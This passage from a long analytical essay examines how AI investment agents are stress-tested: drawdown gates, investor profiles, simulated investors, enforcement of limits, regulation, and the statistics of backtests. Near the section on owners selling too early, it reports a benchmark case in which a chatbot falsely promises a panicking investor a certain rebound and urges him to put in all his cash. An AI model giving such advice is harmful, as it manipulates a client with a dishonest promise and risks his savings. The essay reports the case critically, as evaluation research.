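Zhao and colleagues call the June failures a "compliance trap" because the six models kept to every allocation limit but held small amounts of cryptocurrency, which lost 50% to 70% of its value in 2022. The conservative cap allowed this because it covers shares and crypto together. If shares fall 10%, crypto falls 60% and everything else stays flat, a portfolio with 40% in shares and no crypto loses 4%, while one with 25% in shares and 15% in crypto loses 11.5%, even though both count as 40% under the cap.

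The crypto explanation is plausible but probably incomplete. If crypto falls 60%, a 5% holding lowers the portfolio's value by only 3 percentage points, so the other 7 points of a 10% loss must come from elsewhere. Shares, bonds and real estate also fell that year. Unless crypto made up closer to 15% of the portfolio, it was one cause among several.

It's also doubtful that all six models obeyed every rule. The June paper gives each model an alignment score for how well it kept to its share cap, bond floor and value-at-risk limit. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Hunyuan3-Preview scored much lower for a conservative investor than for the other investors. A lower score means the models kept to their limits less well, but Zhao and colleagues interpret the difference as a sign that the models adapted to tighter limits.

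In a clearer example of the same distinction from the latest version, DeepSeek-V4-Flash followed the exposure limits most often among the balanced portfolios in 2024, 81.8% of the time, but was the only model to fail the gate. Three models that never met both limits passed. Compliance was measured in 2024 and drawdown in the stress windows, so DeepSeek-V4-Flash may have broken its limits during the Covid crash. Even so, good compliance in a calm year did not predict how much a portfolio would lose in a crisis.

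Good reasoning doesn't guarantee a safe outcome either. The June version gave each model a combined score for all five stages of the decision cycle, with a penalty for each drop in quality from one stage to the next. In the 2022 window, GLM-5.1 scored higher than Qwen3.6-Plus for a conservative investor (0.463 compared with 0.448) but had a larger drawdown (12.38% compared with 9.84%). Both scores were below 0.50, the benchmark's threshold for calling a model "risk-safe" in that window, although Qwen3.6-Plus passed the gate.

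Process rules are useful alongside outcome rules because a gate covers only three past crises, and the next one will be different. A portfolio with 80% in shares might pass all three windows because its shares happened to hold up, but a cap on shares would still limit the damage if they fell next time. Process rules are also easier to check, since an owner can see today's holdings but not next year's drawdown. Evaluators can use both kinds of rule, as long as they don't treat passing one as evidence of passing the other.

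### Cash, near misses and luck

The easiest way to pass a drawdown gate is to hold only cash, which may be perfectly safe but doesn't require an AI system. A cash-only agent has a drawdown of about zero, so it passes for every profile, and it also satisfies every exposure limit in the table above.

Real portfolios can come close to this. In the June version, the minimum-variance portfolio, which holds whatever mix looks least volatile, had a maximum stress drawdown of only 4.20%. The figure was 5.30% for covariance risk parity, which balances how much risk each asset adds to the portfolio. Both would pass the conservative gate easily, but in 2024 they returned 2.45% and 3.71%, less than the 4% the benchmark assumes for cash.

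A gate also treats every failure alike. For a conservative investor, drawdowns of 11% and 40% both fail, although the first is a nuisance and the second may ruin a retirement. A gate can also separate nearly identical results. In June, Qwen3.6-Plus passed with a drawdown of 9.84% and Hunyuan3-Preview failed with 10.40%, a difference too small to justify opposite conclusions about the two models.

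Zhao and colleagues rescaled the limits to test how much their exact values matter, and 27 of 360 checks (7.5%) changed, so most results weren't close to the limits. But each check covers only one window, and a single changed window can reverse a verdict. The 360 checks are presumably 90 combinations of model, profile and window at four scales, which would make 120 verdicts of three windows each. In the worst case, each of the 27 changes could reverse a different verdict, or 22.5% of the total.

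A rule that requires a pass in every window also gets stricter as the evaluator adds windows. Suppose a system has an independent 63% chance of passing each of three windows. Its chance of passing all three is 0.63 × 0.63 × 0.63, or 25%. To have a 90% chance of passing all three, it would need about a 96.5% chance in each.

The windows probably aren't independent, because a system that always holds little stock tends to pass all of them. If they were perfectly dependent, the overall chance of passing would stay at 63%. The true chance is likely to be between 63% and the product of the separate pass rates, so an evaluator shouldn't rely on that product. It's better to run the system through all the windows several times and count how often it passes every one.

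Results on a fixed historical window still depend partly on chance because language models vary from run to run. When Wang changed only the random seed, a model's return shifted by 5.2 percentage points on average. Drawdowns may vary less than returns, but a margin of half a point still seems well within the run-to-run variation.

This variation also makes a gate easy to game. A system with a 25% chance of passing has a 76% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. If the developer reports only the successful attempt, a pass means very little. The evaluator needs to set the number of runs in advance and report all of them.

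Window boundaries can hide losses too. A portfolio that loses 8% in each of two consecutive windows passes a 10% loss limit both times, but its owner is down 15.4%. This isn't a problem in PORTBENCH, whose windows are years apart, but it would be if an evaluator divided a long decline into quarters.

### Conditions that repair the gate

Each of these problems needs a different fix:

| Problem | Added condition | What can still get through |
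|---|---|---|
| The system holds only cash | A minimum return over a longer period that includes a rise | A fixed, cautious mix of shares and cash |
| A simple mix would do as well | A comparison with a baseline that meets the same loss limit | An advantage that came from luck |
| The system passes by a hair | A safety margin, with the size of every loss reported | A crisis worse than any of the windows |
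| One run was lucky | Several runs, with the number fixed in advance | A model that remembers the crisis |

The minimum return should apply over a full cycle, with a fall and a recovery, rather than to each stress window separately. Requiring a profit during the Covid crash would reject almost every sensible portfolio that holds shares, and might reward systems that gamble on a rebound.

These conditions can change which models pass. In the June results, four models passed the conservative gate. If they also had to return at least 4% in 2024, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B would fail, because it earned 3.58%. The other three earned between 7.17% and 9.13%. Adding a safety margin that allowed no drawdown above 8% would also remove Qwen3.6-Plus.

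Whether the models pass depends on the baseline. None of the four matched the equal-weight portfolio's Sharpe ratio of 0.740 in 2024, so all of them fail against it. Covariance risk parity stayed well inside the drawdown limit and returned 3.71%. The three models that met the minimum return all earned more than that, so they pass against this baseline. Covariance risk parity seems the more reasonable baseline for conservative money, since an equal-weight portfolio breaks the investor's own limits and so isn't a real alternative.

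A system that passes ten runs out of ten could still have a true failure rate as high as 26% (the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval). Repeated runs also measure only the model's own variation, since every run replays the same history. Passing even a much-improved gate wouldn't prove that a system is safe, and Zhao and colleagues warn that passing theirs "does not certify safety".

### Limits while the system runs

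A gate is a pass-or-fail rule applied to test results before anyone accepts the system. It can reject a dangerous system but can't stop a loss once the system is trading. A run-time limit constrains the system while it operates, for example by requiring at least 30% in cash. This can reduce a loss, but it doesn't show that the system makes good decisions.

A run-time limit can be written in the prompt or built into the account. The model may ignore or misread a limit in the prompt, but one built into the account applies whatever the model does. In rta-bench-1, for example, the simulator allows at most ten stocks at a time and no order above 1% of a stock's average daily volume.

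Wang tested several prompt rules on GPT-5.6 Luna, using nine large stocks and index funds. Six pairs of runs, two in each of the three market periods, compared each rule with the ordinary prompt. The most effective individual risk rule was to hold at least 30% cash when the market label was "uncertain" or "risk-off". It reduced the share of money in stocks in all six pairs, by an average of 30.3 percentage points, and lowered maximum drawdown by 9.4 points.

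That could easily change whether an agent passes a gate. An agent with a 28% drawdown would fail the balanced gate, but it would pass if its drawdown were 9.4 points smaller. It wouldn't be any better at choosing investments, since none of the rules in this study improved its choice of stocks. The cash rule also had no measurable effect on return (the average change was −5.6 points, with a 95% interval from −19.4 to +4.5).

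Wang reports results by year for three other prompts. One combined the cash rule with a 25% cap per stock, a stop-loss (selling any stock that has lost 8% since the agent bought it) and a tilt toward stocks trading above their 200-day average price. The other two required only that the agent always hold a fixed share in cash. All figures are percentage-point changes from the ordinary prompt. The 2026 column is calculated from the other two years and the overall average.

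| Prompt | Share in stocks | Maximum drawdown | Return, 2022 | Return, 2020 | Return, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four risk rules | −28.1 | −8.0 | +12.6 | −25.5 | about −10 |
| At least 30% cash | −36.7 | −12.7 | +11.9 | −21.4 | about −3 |
| At least 50% cash | −49.6 | −18.4 | +24.3 | −24.8 | about +1 |

All three prompts helped in the 2022 bear market but reduced returns in 2020, when the market rebounded. A rule based only on drawdown would count them as improvements despite the lower returns in 2020. Requiring a minimum full-year return would catch this problem.

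The plain cash requirements did about as well as the more elaborate rules, or better. The stop-loss may have been harmful, since the stocks the agent held under it contributed 5.8 points less to return. When a simple limit works as well as a complex one, it is usually the better choice because the owner can understand and check it.

An earlier pilot shows why these results need repeating. With three models and one run per period, the same four risk rules raised returns by 7.3 points on average and helped in eight of nine pairs. In the later study, they lowered returns by 7.5 points. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because the models differed and both intervals included zero. But a developer who had stopped after the pilot would probably have advertised the rules as a way to raise returns.

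The agent also followed the cash rules less precisely than the headline results suggest. Even an agent with all its money in stocks could meet a 30% cash requirement by cutting its stock share by 30 points. This one cut it by 36.7 points, so it held more cash than the prompt required. The extra cash would limit losses in a crash but reduce gains in a rally. If the exact share matters, the account should enforce it.

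Rules that respond to losses can also act too late when prices move fast. Suppose a portfolio has 60% in stocks, is already down 5% and has a stop-loss that sells everything at 8%. If stocks then fall 12% in one day, as the S&P 500 did on 16 March 2020, and the stop-loss acts only at the close, the drawdown reaches 11.8% before any sale. A cap on stocks works better here because it limits exposure before prices fall. A stop-loss also needs a rule for buying back.

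Looser account rules had limited effect in Wang's short-selling experiment. Across its 54 runs, three models each traded in three kinds of account, including a margin account that allowed positions worth up to twice the portfolio. Wang stated this limit in the prompt, but no model borrowed to use the extra room. Positions in the margin runs averaged 47% of the portfolio. The highest figure in any run was 125%, which the agent reached through price changes between decisions rather than larger orders. A limit check run only when the agent trades would not have detected that rise.

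## How the verdict depends on the investor

In PORTBENCH's replay of the 2022 decline, GLM-5.1 had a maximum drawdown of 14.06% when it managed money for a conservative investor and 14.73% when it managed money for a balanced one. The first drawdown exceeds the conservative investor's 10% limit, while the second, though slightly larger, is well within the balanced investor's 20% limit. Whether a drawdown of this size is acceptable depends on the investor, so an evaluator has to describe the investor as carefully as the system.

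### What an investor profile contains

An investor profile describes the risk limits and circumstances of the person or fund that owns the money. Four of these matter most for a stress test: how much loss the investor is prepared to accept (willingness), how much loss their finances can absorb before their plans have to change (capacity), how long they can leave the money invested (time horizon), and how much they have to withdraw along the way (need for cash). A label such as "aggressive" usually describes only willingness.

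Capacity can be written as a percentage:

capacity = (portfolio value − smallest value that still pays for the person's plans) / portfolio value

A 70-year-old retiree might have $500,000, withdraw $30,000 a year and say that a 35% fall wouldn't bother her. If she needs at least $400,000 for her plans, her capacity for loss is only 20%. The sensible drawdown limit is the smaller of the two numbers, so an AI investor that loses 30% fails for her, even though she says she could tolerate that loss.

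Her withdrawals make a fall worse. Suppose the portfolio drops 35% to $325,000 and stays there for two years while she takes out $60,000. If prices then rise 54%, back to their old level, she ends up with about $408,000. That is about $32,000 less than the $440,000 she would have if prices had never moved, because she had to sell at low prices to pay her bills. A backtest without withdrawals, like PORTBENCH's, leaves out this loss.

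A cautious 30-year-old has the opposite problem. He has $40,000 in a retirement account, a secure job, separate emergency savings and 35 years until he needs the money. He could lose half the money without changing his plans, but he says he would accept only a 10% loss. The same rule gives him a 10% limit, though the case for it is weaker because his caution is expensive. If his caution leads to a portfolio that earns 3% a year after inflation instead of 6%, he retires with about $113,000 instead of $307,000. An adviser could reasonably try to change his mind, but it would be a mistake to ignore his answer, since he might sell everything in the first bad market.

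If he plans to use the same $40,000 as a house deposit in two years, his capacity for loss nearly disappears, because the market can take longer than that to recover. The S&P 500 took about five and a half years to regain its October 2007 peak. His age, income and temperament haven't changed, so age is a poor substitute for time horizon.

### What changed when PORTBENCH changed the investor

The table shows how often the models stayed within both exposure limits that Zhao and colleagues set for each profile. All figures are averages for the ten models in 2024.

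| Profile | Decisions within both limits | Return | Maximum drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 2% | 10.0% | 7.1% |
| Balanced | 28% | 12.6% | 9.3% |
| Aggressive | 75% | 16.5% | 11.8% |

Switching from the conservative to the aggressive profile raised the proportion of money in shares and crypto by 17.5 percentage points on average, and lowered the proportion in bonds and cash by 16.2 points. The shift was in the right direction but small, given that the cap on shares and crypto rises from 40% to 90%. That isn't necessarily an error, because an aggressive investor doesn't have to use the whole allowance. The bigger problem is that the conservative portfolios almost never met their limits.

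Some models' results barely changed with the investor's profile. DeepSeek-V4-Pro returned 10.07% for the conservative investor and 10.34% for the aggressive one, with slightly lower volatility for the aggressive one. GLM-5.1's returns differed much more, at 11.82% for the conservative investor and 21.00% for the aggressive one.

The labels were even less reliable in the Covid window. Three of the ten models had a deeper drawdown for the conservative investor than for the aggressive one. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's drawdown, for example, was 17.69% for the conservative investor and 16.47% for the aggressive one. Across all three stress windows, the only portfolio with a drawdown above 20% was for a balanced investor, not an aggressive one. Each result comes from one run, so some of these reversals may be noise.

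In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, the aggressive profile raised returns for all ten models in 2020 but lowered them for nine in 2022. A firm could therefore accurately advertise its aggressive setting with the 2020 results or its conservative setting with the 2022 results.

The Sharpe ratio can obscure the extra loss. When both portfolios trail cash, the riskier one has the better ratio if its volatility is higher by a larger factor than its shortfall. In 2022, five models had a better ratio for the aggressive investor, but four of them had lower returns and deeper drawdowns for that investor.

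Dividing the drawdown by the investor's limit is more useful here. By that measure, the conservative investors had more reason to be dissatisfied in 2022, even though their portfolios fell less. Their average drawdown was 12.1%, or 1.2 times their limit, while the aggressive portfolios averaged 16.8%, or about half of theirs.

### Simulated investors

PORTBENCH's investor profiles are sets of limits, so the test can't show what happens when an investor panics or ignores advice. SHIJIANBENCH, which tests chatbots that advise on Chinese funds, adds a simulated investor who decides what to do with the advice. Gong and colleagues created 27 of these investors by combining three risk profiles, three levels of financial knowledge and three wealth bands (below 50,000 yuan, 50,000 to 200,000, and above 200,000). Each investor consists of several language model agents. One focuses on losses, one on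 gains and one on what other people are doing, while a fourth makes the decision. Every investor goes through the same market history with and without the adviser, and the difference between the two runs measures the adviser's effect.

Gong and colleagues then weight the three risk profiles by their shares among 7,199 real users: 5.0% conservative, 53.0% balanced and 42.0% aggressive. These weights make sense for estimating how a platform's customers would do on average, but they make it easy to miss harm to conservative investors. If advice lowered the conservative investors' score by 10 points and raised everyone else's by 1 point, the weighted average would still rise by almost half a point.

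The main results therefore give one score for the whole population in each market regime. Investor outcomes count for 70% of the score, business value to the provider (such as whether customers stay and deposit more money) for 20%, and message quality for 10%.

| Adviser | Bear | Sideways | Bull | Investor outcomes, full period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 | 62.1 | 57.5 | 47.6 | 64.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.7 | 57.2 | 47.3 | 64.1 |
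| GPT-5 | 60.8 | 56.2 | 46.4 | 64.1 |
| Fixed rules using the investor's profile | 61.0 | 51.5 | 45.3 | 64.9 |
| Neutral information only | 52.8 | 49.7 | 40.5 | 61.0 |
| Fin-R1, a finance model | 56.9 | 42.7 | 33.1 | 58.7 |

DeepSeek V4 had the highest total score in all three regimes, but the fixed rules had the best investor outcomes over the full period. DeepSeek's lead in the full-period total came entirely from the quality of its messages. Better messages may matter to a customer who wants to understand the advice, but they don't reduce drawdown. Every adviser scored lowest in the bull market, including the one that gave only neutral information, so that pattern probably comes from the scoring or the simulated investors rather than the advice.

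Gong and colleagues checked the simulation against real users whose data they hadn't used to tune it. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored 0.87 for the riskiness of portfolios, 0.72 for extra buying on the market's best days and 0.79 for extra selling on its worst days. Each score measures the error against a tolerance that experts chose, not the share of predictions that were right. A looser tolerance would have produced higher scores.

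Simulated investors like these can reasonably represent a group of investors, and they let an evaluator compare two advisers on the same people and the same market without risking anyone's savings. But they are a poor guide to what a particular retiree would do. The 27 investors also don't vary systematically by time horizon or need for cash, so the test can't show whether an adviser would treat the house buyer differently from the retirement saver.

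### Advice from early chatbots

In *Biased echoes*, Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann asked ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini how to invest $10,000. The baseline prompts gave an age (15, 30 or 50) and a willingness to take risks (not too many, some or a lot). The researchers ran each of the 27 combinations of chatbot, age and risk level ten times, for a total of 270 prompts.

Across four studies in the journal PLOS ONE, the recommended portfolios were riskier than a global share fund in five ways. They had too much in US shares, a few sectors, recent trends and actively managed investments, and their fees were higher. Changing the prompts to counter these biases helped only partly.

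The models are now very old (ChatGPT was version 3.5), so these results are mostly of historical interest. The design is still a useful warning because the prompt left out much of the investor's profile. A 50-year-old with a large pension and a 50-year-old about to lose a job would have typed the same prompt. A good adviser would have asked about income, withdrawals and when the person would need the money.

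A global share fund is also an odd benchmark for a 50-year-old who wants little risk, because it holds only shares. Winder and colleagues measured performance from July 2023 to January 2025, when share prices mostly rose, so the returns don't show how much an investor following the advice would have lost in a bear market.

### Prompting, training and outside enforcement

The easiest way to apply an investor's profile is to state it in the prompt. PORTBENCH's conservative portfolios suggest that this is unreliable, although its prompt for portfolio weights didn't repeat the profile's limits.

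*FINPERSONA-BENCH* (Safder, Gull and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an investor profile stated once keeps its influence. In the test, 18 models traded a single invented asset. The target cash holding was 100% for an agent told to preserve capital, 50% for a balanced one and 20% for a growth-seeking one. Some agents had the profile only in their standing instructions, while others also received a reminder at every decision. In a simulated crash, the difference in behavior between the two groups was 4.4 times as large in the last quarter of the test as in the first.

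Safder and colleagues conclude that the profile loses influence as market information accumulates. That explanation is doubtful because, by their description, the agents without reminders received their full instructions and only the current market observation at each decision, so little text could have accumulated. The gap might instead have grown because small early differences in holdings added up.

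The paper's formula for portfolio value also looks wrong. Under the printed formula, an agent that holds only stock through a 50% fall and then sells everything gets its full starting value back. The 4.4 figure deserves little weight if it depends on this formula.

The results in flat markets are more convincing because they are based only on the distance from the cash target. Reminders helped the conservative agents and made the aggressive ones worse. Perhaps a reminder to pursue growth encourages trading even when there is no reason to trade. A test that replaced the reminder with irrelevant regulatory text of the same length suggested that the effect came from the reminder's content, not just from extra text near the end of the prompt.

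An agent can also describe the investor's profile correctly and then ignore it. *CLQT* (Qu and Chen, 2026) found that agents' portfolios systematically failed to follow their stated analysis, in both backtests and live tests. An evaluator should therefore check the portfolio weights even when the explanation sounds suitably cautious.

A second approach is to train the limits into the model. In November 2026, Yıldız and colleagues did this with a numerical model that divides money among ten funds. Their investment mandate, the set of rules that a fund's manager has to follow, changes with the market regime:

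| Rule | Bull | Bear | Crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | 40–80% | 15–50% | 0–30% |
| Bonds | 10–40% | 25–60% | 30–100% |
| Commodities | At least 0% | At least 5% | At least 15% |
| Concentration score | At most 0.35 | At most 0.28 | At most 0.40 |

The concentration score is the sum of the squared weights. It is 0.10 for ten equal holdings and 1 for a single holding.

During training, the model generates eight slightly different portfolios for each market situation. The program measures how far each portfolio is inside or outside every limit, turns each distance into a score between 0 and 1, and multiplies the scores. A low average across the eight portfolios adds a penalty to the training objective. A portfolio gets full credit for a limit once it is inside by 0.02 (two percentage points for the limits on shares, bonds and commodities), so the penalty doesn't push the model to be more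 cautious than the mandate requires.

On data from 2021 to 2026, the trained model broke at least one rule on 4.8% of days, with nothing correcting its choices. Models trained only for returns broke the rules on 96% to 98% of days, and one trained with a simpler penalty broke them on 33.4%. This is a large improvement, but 4.8% still means about 12 trading days a year. Yıldız and colleagues point out that good returns can't excuse a breach of a mandate.

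The third approach is to enforce the profile outside the model. *BiasMix-Finance* (2026) tests a program that checks each proposed portfolio against limits on volatility, fees, concentration and asset types, and replaces any that fail with the nearest permitted portfolio. Suppose a model proposes 60% shares, 30% bonds and 10% cash, and the only limit is at most 40% in shares. The nearest permitted portfolio has 40% shares, 40% bonds and 20% cash, because splitting the removed 20 points equally between bonds and cash gives the smallest sum of squared changes in the weights, the usual measure of distance.

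The benchmark in *BiasMix-Finance* uses prompts that push the model toward poor decisions, such as chasing energy shares or ignoring fees. The paper reports that between 47.6% and 85.7% of portfolios broke at least one limit before correction, depending on the model and how the researchers ran it. The test set has 21 scenarios, so these percentages presumably mean 10 and 18 failures. The sample is small and intentionally difficult, but it shows why a check outside the model is useful.

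Outside enforcement seems the best choice for any limit that the owner can write as a number. It can guarantee that a trade respects a cap on shares, and changing the cap means changing one figure. The model from Yıldız and colleagues takes the market regime as an input but not the limits, so a new limit would require more training. However, the nearest permitted portfolio isn't necessarily a good one. In the example above, half of the money taken out of shares goes into bonds, which would have lost money in 2022. Prompting is useful for circumstances that are hard to express as a cap, such as a planned house purchase. Training could reduce how often the outside check has to change a trade.

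### Suitability duties in the EU and US

In the EU, Article 25 of MiFID II, the main directive on investment services, requires firms that give investment advice or manage portfolios to ask about the client's knowledge and experience, financial situation and objectives. Their recommendations must fit both the client's risk tolerance and ability to bear losses, so a firm can't use the retiree's enthusiasm to justify a loss she can't afford.

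The detailed rules, in Delegated Regulation 2017/565, add the client's time horizon. Under these rules, using an automated system doesn't reduce the firm's responsibility for assessing suitability. A portfolio manager has to tell a retail client when the portfolio has fallen 10% since the start of the reporting period, and again at each further 10%. Unlike a drawdown limit, this threshold resets every period, so a large loss spread over two periods may not trigger a notice.

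In the US, Regulation Best Interest has applied to brokers' recommendations to retail customers since June 2020. A broker needs a reasonable basis for believing that a recommendation is in the particular customer's best interest, given factors such as the customer's age, financial situation, time horizon, need for cash and risk tolerance. The rule generally doesn't require the broker to monitor the account afterwards. Registered investment advisers, who often manage portfolios continuously, have a separate fiduciary duty under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940.

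Regulators have mostly applied these existing duties to AI. The European Securities and Markets Authority said in May 2024 that firms using AI in retail investment services must still meet their MiFID II obligations, even when staff use tools such as ChatGPT without management's approval. FINRA, which oversees US brokers, reminded its members in Regulatory Notice 24-09 that its rules apply to generative AI. Neither document sets a maximum drawdown for an AI adviser or a stress test it must pass.

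These duties may not protect someone who connects their own AI agent to a brokerage account, as Robinhood allows. If the broker makes no recommendation, Regulation Best Interest probably doesn't cover the agent's choices. In that case, perhaps nobody has checked whether the portfolio suits the customer.

### When the owner sells too early

The European authority's guidelines on suitability say a firm could ask clients how much loss they would accept over a given period, instead of whether they feel comfortable with risk. This is a better question, but one answer isn't enough to set a drawdown limit. A client who accepts "a 20% loss" may mean 20% of the money originally invested. If a portfolio goes from 100 to 150 and then to 120, its drawdown from its peak is 20%, but the client is still 20% ahead. Some people wouldn't mind this fall, while others would feel they had lost 30.

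Small errors in the answer also matter. With PORTBENCH's balanced limit of 20%, nine of the ten models pass. If the investor's true limit were 15%, only three would pass, and at 25% all ten would. Few people are likely to know their own limit to within five points, especially if they have never owned shares in a crash. An evaluator should report the result for a range of limits, and ask separately about income, debts and planned withdrawals.

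An investor may sincerely state a loss limit but sell before reaching it. Suppose a system has an 18% drawdown and then recovers completely. It passes for an investor who said she could accept 20%, but if she panics and sells at 15%, she keeps that loss and misses the recovery. The evaluator can test for this by adding a rule to the backtest that sells everything at half or three-quarters of the stated limit. If the result is acceptable only without this rule, the system may be unsuitable for someone who has never been through a large fall.

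The owner may also be forced to sell. Recessions can cut share prices and jobs at the same time, so the capacity to bear losses can shrink just as the portfolio falls. If the 30-year-old's $40,000 drops to $28,000 and he loses his job, he might have to withdraw $10,000, more than a third of what remains, once his emergency savings run out. His questionnaire would still show a secure income and a 35-year horizon.

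Persuading people not to sell can help them, but an adviser can do it dishonestly. In one of Gong and colleagues' example cases, a chatbot tells a panicking investor that the market will definitely rebound and that he should invest all his remaining cash. The simulated investor goes from 90% invested to about 100%, whereas without the adviser he holds his position. The benchmark disqualifies this advice for promising a recovery. A test based only on returns might have rewarded it if the market had risen.

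## How much a test in one kind of market can prove

Suppose a developer says that an AI investor protects its owners in bear markets, and the evidence is a backtest of 2022 in which the system lost 4% while the market lost 19%. The backtest supports the claim only if two premises hold:

1. The result is better than luck would plausibly produce.
2. The model didn't already know what happened in 2022.

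If nothing about the system caused a good test result, the result may not repeat. If the system had already read about the test period, it may do worse next time, because it can't have read about the next bear market in advance. A test also has to rule out both problems in the kind of market the claim is about, so even a flawless test in a rising market is poor evidence about a falling one.

### The error in a Sharpe ratio

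A backtest's Sharpe ratio is only an estimate, and short samples make it a very rough one. If daily returns are independent, the standard error of their average is the daily volatility divided by the square root of the number of days. Dividing by volatility and annualising gives a simple approximation:

standard error of an annualised Sharpe ratio ≈ 1 / √(years observed)

| Sample | Standard error | Sharpe ratio needed to rule out zero |
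|---|---|---|
| Four months (PORTBENCH's 2020 window) | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| Eight months (PORTBENCH's 2022 window) | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| One year | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Twenty years | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The last column uses the usual 95% confidence level, or about two standard errors. A broad share index has a long-run Sharpe ratio of about 0.5, so it would take about 15 years of data to show that its true ratio is above zero. Measuring prices more often doesn't help, because the precision of the estimate depends on how many years the data covers.

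Wang estimated the same uncertainty by resampling the daily returns of 26 runs. The median 95% interval was 3.9 wide, almost exactly what the formula gives for one year. So an agent with a measured ratio of 0.5 in a year-long bear market could have a true ratio anywhere from about −1.5, which is terrible, to 2.5, which is excellent.

### Paired comparisons and shared price paths

An evaluator can get a more precise answer by comparing the system with a baseline on the same days, because market moves that affect both cancel out. If the two have similar volatility:

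standard error of the difference in Sharpe ratios ≈ √(2 − 2 × correlation) / √(years observed)

If the correlation is 0.9, the standard error for PORTBENCH's 2022 window falls from 1.2 to 0.55. The models' Sharpe ratios in that window averaged 0.74 below equal weighting, or about 1.4 standard errors. Their average lead of 0.68 in the 2020 window is only 0.9 standard errors. If the correlation were 0.97, the 2022 gap would be about 2.5 standard errors and much harder to attribute to chance. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on the correlation, which an evaluator would have to calculate from the daily returns.

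PORTBENCH's most striking result is that none of its 30 portfolios beat equal weighting in 2022. If each portfolio were an independent coin flip, the chance of this would be about one in a billion. But all 30 traded the same assets over the same eight months, so one shared mistake, such as holding too much of an asset that fell, could have sunk all of them. A standard formula shows how much this matters:

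effective number of tests = n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

If the correlation between the portfolios' gaps is 0.8, the 30 portfolios provide about as much information as 1.2 independent ones. Zhao and colleagues had each portfolio make 35 weekly decisions in the 2022 window, but adding decisions, like adding portfolios, doesn't increase the number of bear markets tested.

Even a perfect test on 2022 data would cover only one bear market, in which interest rates rose and bonds fell along with shares. Very different decisions could do well in a recession in which bonds rise.

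Scoring individual trades uses the same data more efficiently. The agents in Wang's study made 9,101 buys and sells. A sale counted as a success if the stock then lagged SPY. Scored this way, the trades trailed SPY by an average of 0.10% over the next five trading days, with a 95% interval from −0.30% to +0.09%. This estimate is much more precise than any single run's Sharpe ratio could be. But it only tests stock picking, and an agent that picks badly could still protect its owner by moving to cash at the right time.

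### Noise between runs

Language models add their own randomness to the market's. In Wang's tests, 54 pairs of runs with different random seeds differed by an average of 5.2 percentage points. Another 24 pairs with the same seed still differed by an average of 5.4 points, although small code changes between the runs may have contributed. In one case, GPT-5.6 Luna gained 1.5% in the 2026 market on its first run and 16.1% on its second.

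An average gap of 5.2 points implies that a single run's return has a standard deviation of about 4.6 points. An evaluator would need about 18 runs of each model to tell apart two models whose true returns differ by 3 points. The best and worst of Wang's six models were 8.7 points apart in 2026, so three runs of each would barely be enough to tell them apart.

### The best of many trials

Suppose a developer tries 20 prompts on the same year of data, and none of them has any skill. Each Sharpe ratio is a random draw with a standard error of about 1, so the best of the 20 will be about 1.9 on average. With only four months of data, it will be about 3.2. If the developer publishes only the best result, readers will see a high Sharpe ratio that came from trying many prompts.

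David Bailey and Marcos López de Prado proposed a correction in 2014, the deflated Sharpe ratio. It uses the number of trials and the spread of their results to estimate the best ratio that luck would produce. Then it measures how far the published ratio exceeds that figure:

confidence = Φ((published ratio − best ratio expected from luck) / standard error)

Here Φ converts a number of standard errors into a probability under the bell curve. The full version also adjusts the standard error for skewed and extreme returns.

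If the best of the 20 prompts had a ratio of 2.5, an ordinary one-sided test would give a confidence level above 99%. The deflated figure, which accounts for the 20 trials, is only about 73%. This correction would be too harsh if the prompts were near copies of each other, because 20 similar prompts amount to fewer than 20 independent trials. It would be too lenient if the developer had also tried several models, stock lists and date ranges without counting them.

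People outside the project can make this correction only if the developer reports every trial, which seems to be rare. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents*, reviewed 18 studies and found none that corrected for multiple trials. They point out that FinMem's developers chose the risk setting that earned the most during the test period. The developers also reported five repeated trials and a significance test, but neither corrects for that choice.

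The test periods in these studies are also short. Xu and colleagues could measure the length of the longest continuous test on real prices in ten papers, and in eight of them it was less than a year.

### Minimum standards and a Sharpe ratio above 5

Nguyen and Pham (2026), in *Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems*, propose five minimum standards:

1. The test period comes after the model's training, or the developer provides an additional experiment to control for it.
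2. The list of assets matches what an investor could have chosen from on each date.
3. The results cover several separate periods and show how much they vary.
4. Returns are net of commissions, bid-ask spreads and price impact.
5. The test covers several market regimes or includes an explicit stress test.

None of the surveyed systems met all five standards, and none of the eight with published trading results met more than two. The standards also don't cover how many configurations a developer tried, so a system could meet all five and still have a good record only because its developer picked the best of many versions.

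TradingAgents, which met one of the five standards, shows why they are useful. Its developers reported Sharpe ratios of 5.60 to 8.21 on Apple, Alphabet and Amazon shares from January to March 2024. The standard error for three months is about 2, so these ratios are clearly above zero. But that only shows that the system made money, in a quarter when the S&P 500 gained about 10%. Nguyen and Pham consider the result consistent with following a trend in a favorable market. That explanation fits Apple less well, because its shares fell about 11% that quarter, so selection or luck may also have contributed.

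A portfolio can have a very high Sharpe ratio in a short rally without any skill. In the live test in *When Agents Trade* (Qian, Peng and colleagues, 2025), buying Tesla and holding it for two months produced a ratio of 6.00. TradingAgents' results were also much more ordinary over a longer period. Xu and colleagues cite a one-year reproduction on five stocks in which its ratio was 0.43 before costs and 0.22 after.

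Results can also depend heavily on the exact dates. FinMem's reported 23% gain on Microsoft became a 22% loss when researchers used a slightly different test period and included trading costs.

### What the models remember

The second premise often fails for language models. Wang tested this by asking GPT-5.6 Luna how individual stocks had moved over 20-day windows in 2022, without giving it any data. Its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the real moves, and it got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. For periods after its training cutoff, the correlation fell to 0.25, with a 95% interval that included zero.

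In investing, a forecast with a correlation of 0.05 can be valuable, so 0.69 is extremely high. If a trading agent used this memory, its 2022 backtest would look excellent but would be worthless as evidence.

Recall varied a lot between models. For 2022, the correlation was 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.24 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.06 for Llama 3.2 3B, so an evaluator can't assume that all models remember a period equally well.

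A model can remember a period without using that memory to trade. The table compares GPT-5.6 Luna's average results in Wang's blind runs, which hid names and dates, with those in the named runs. Each average covers six runs.

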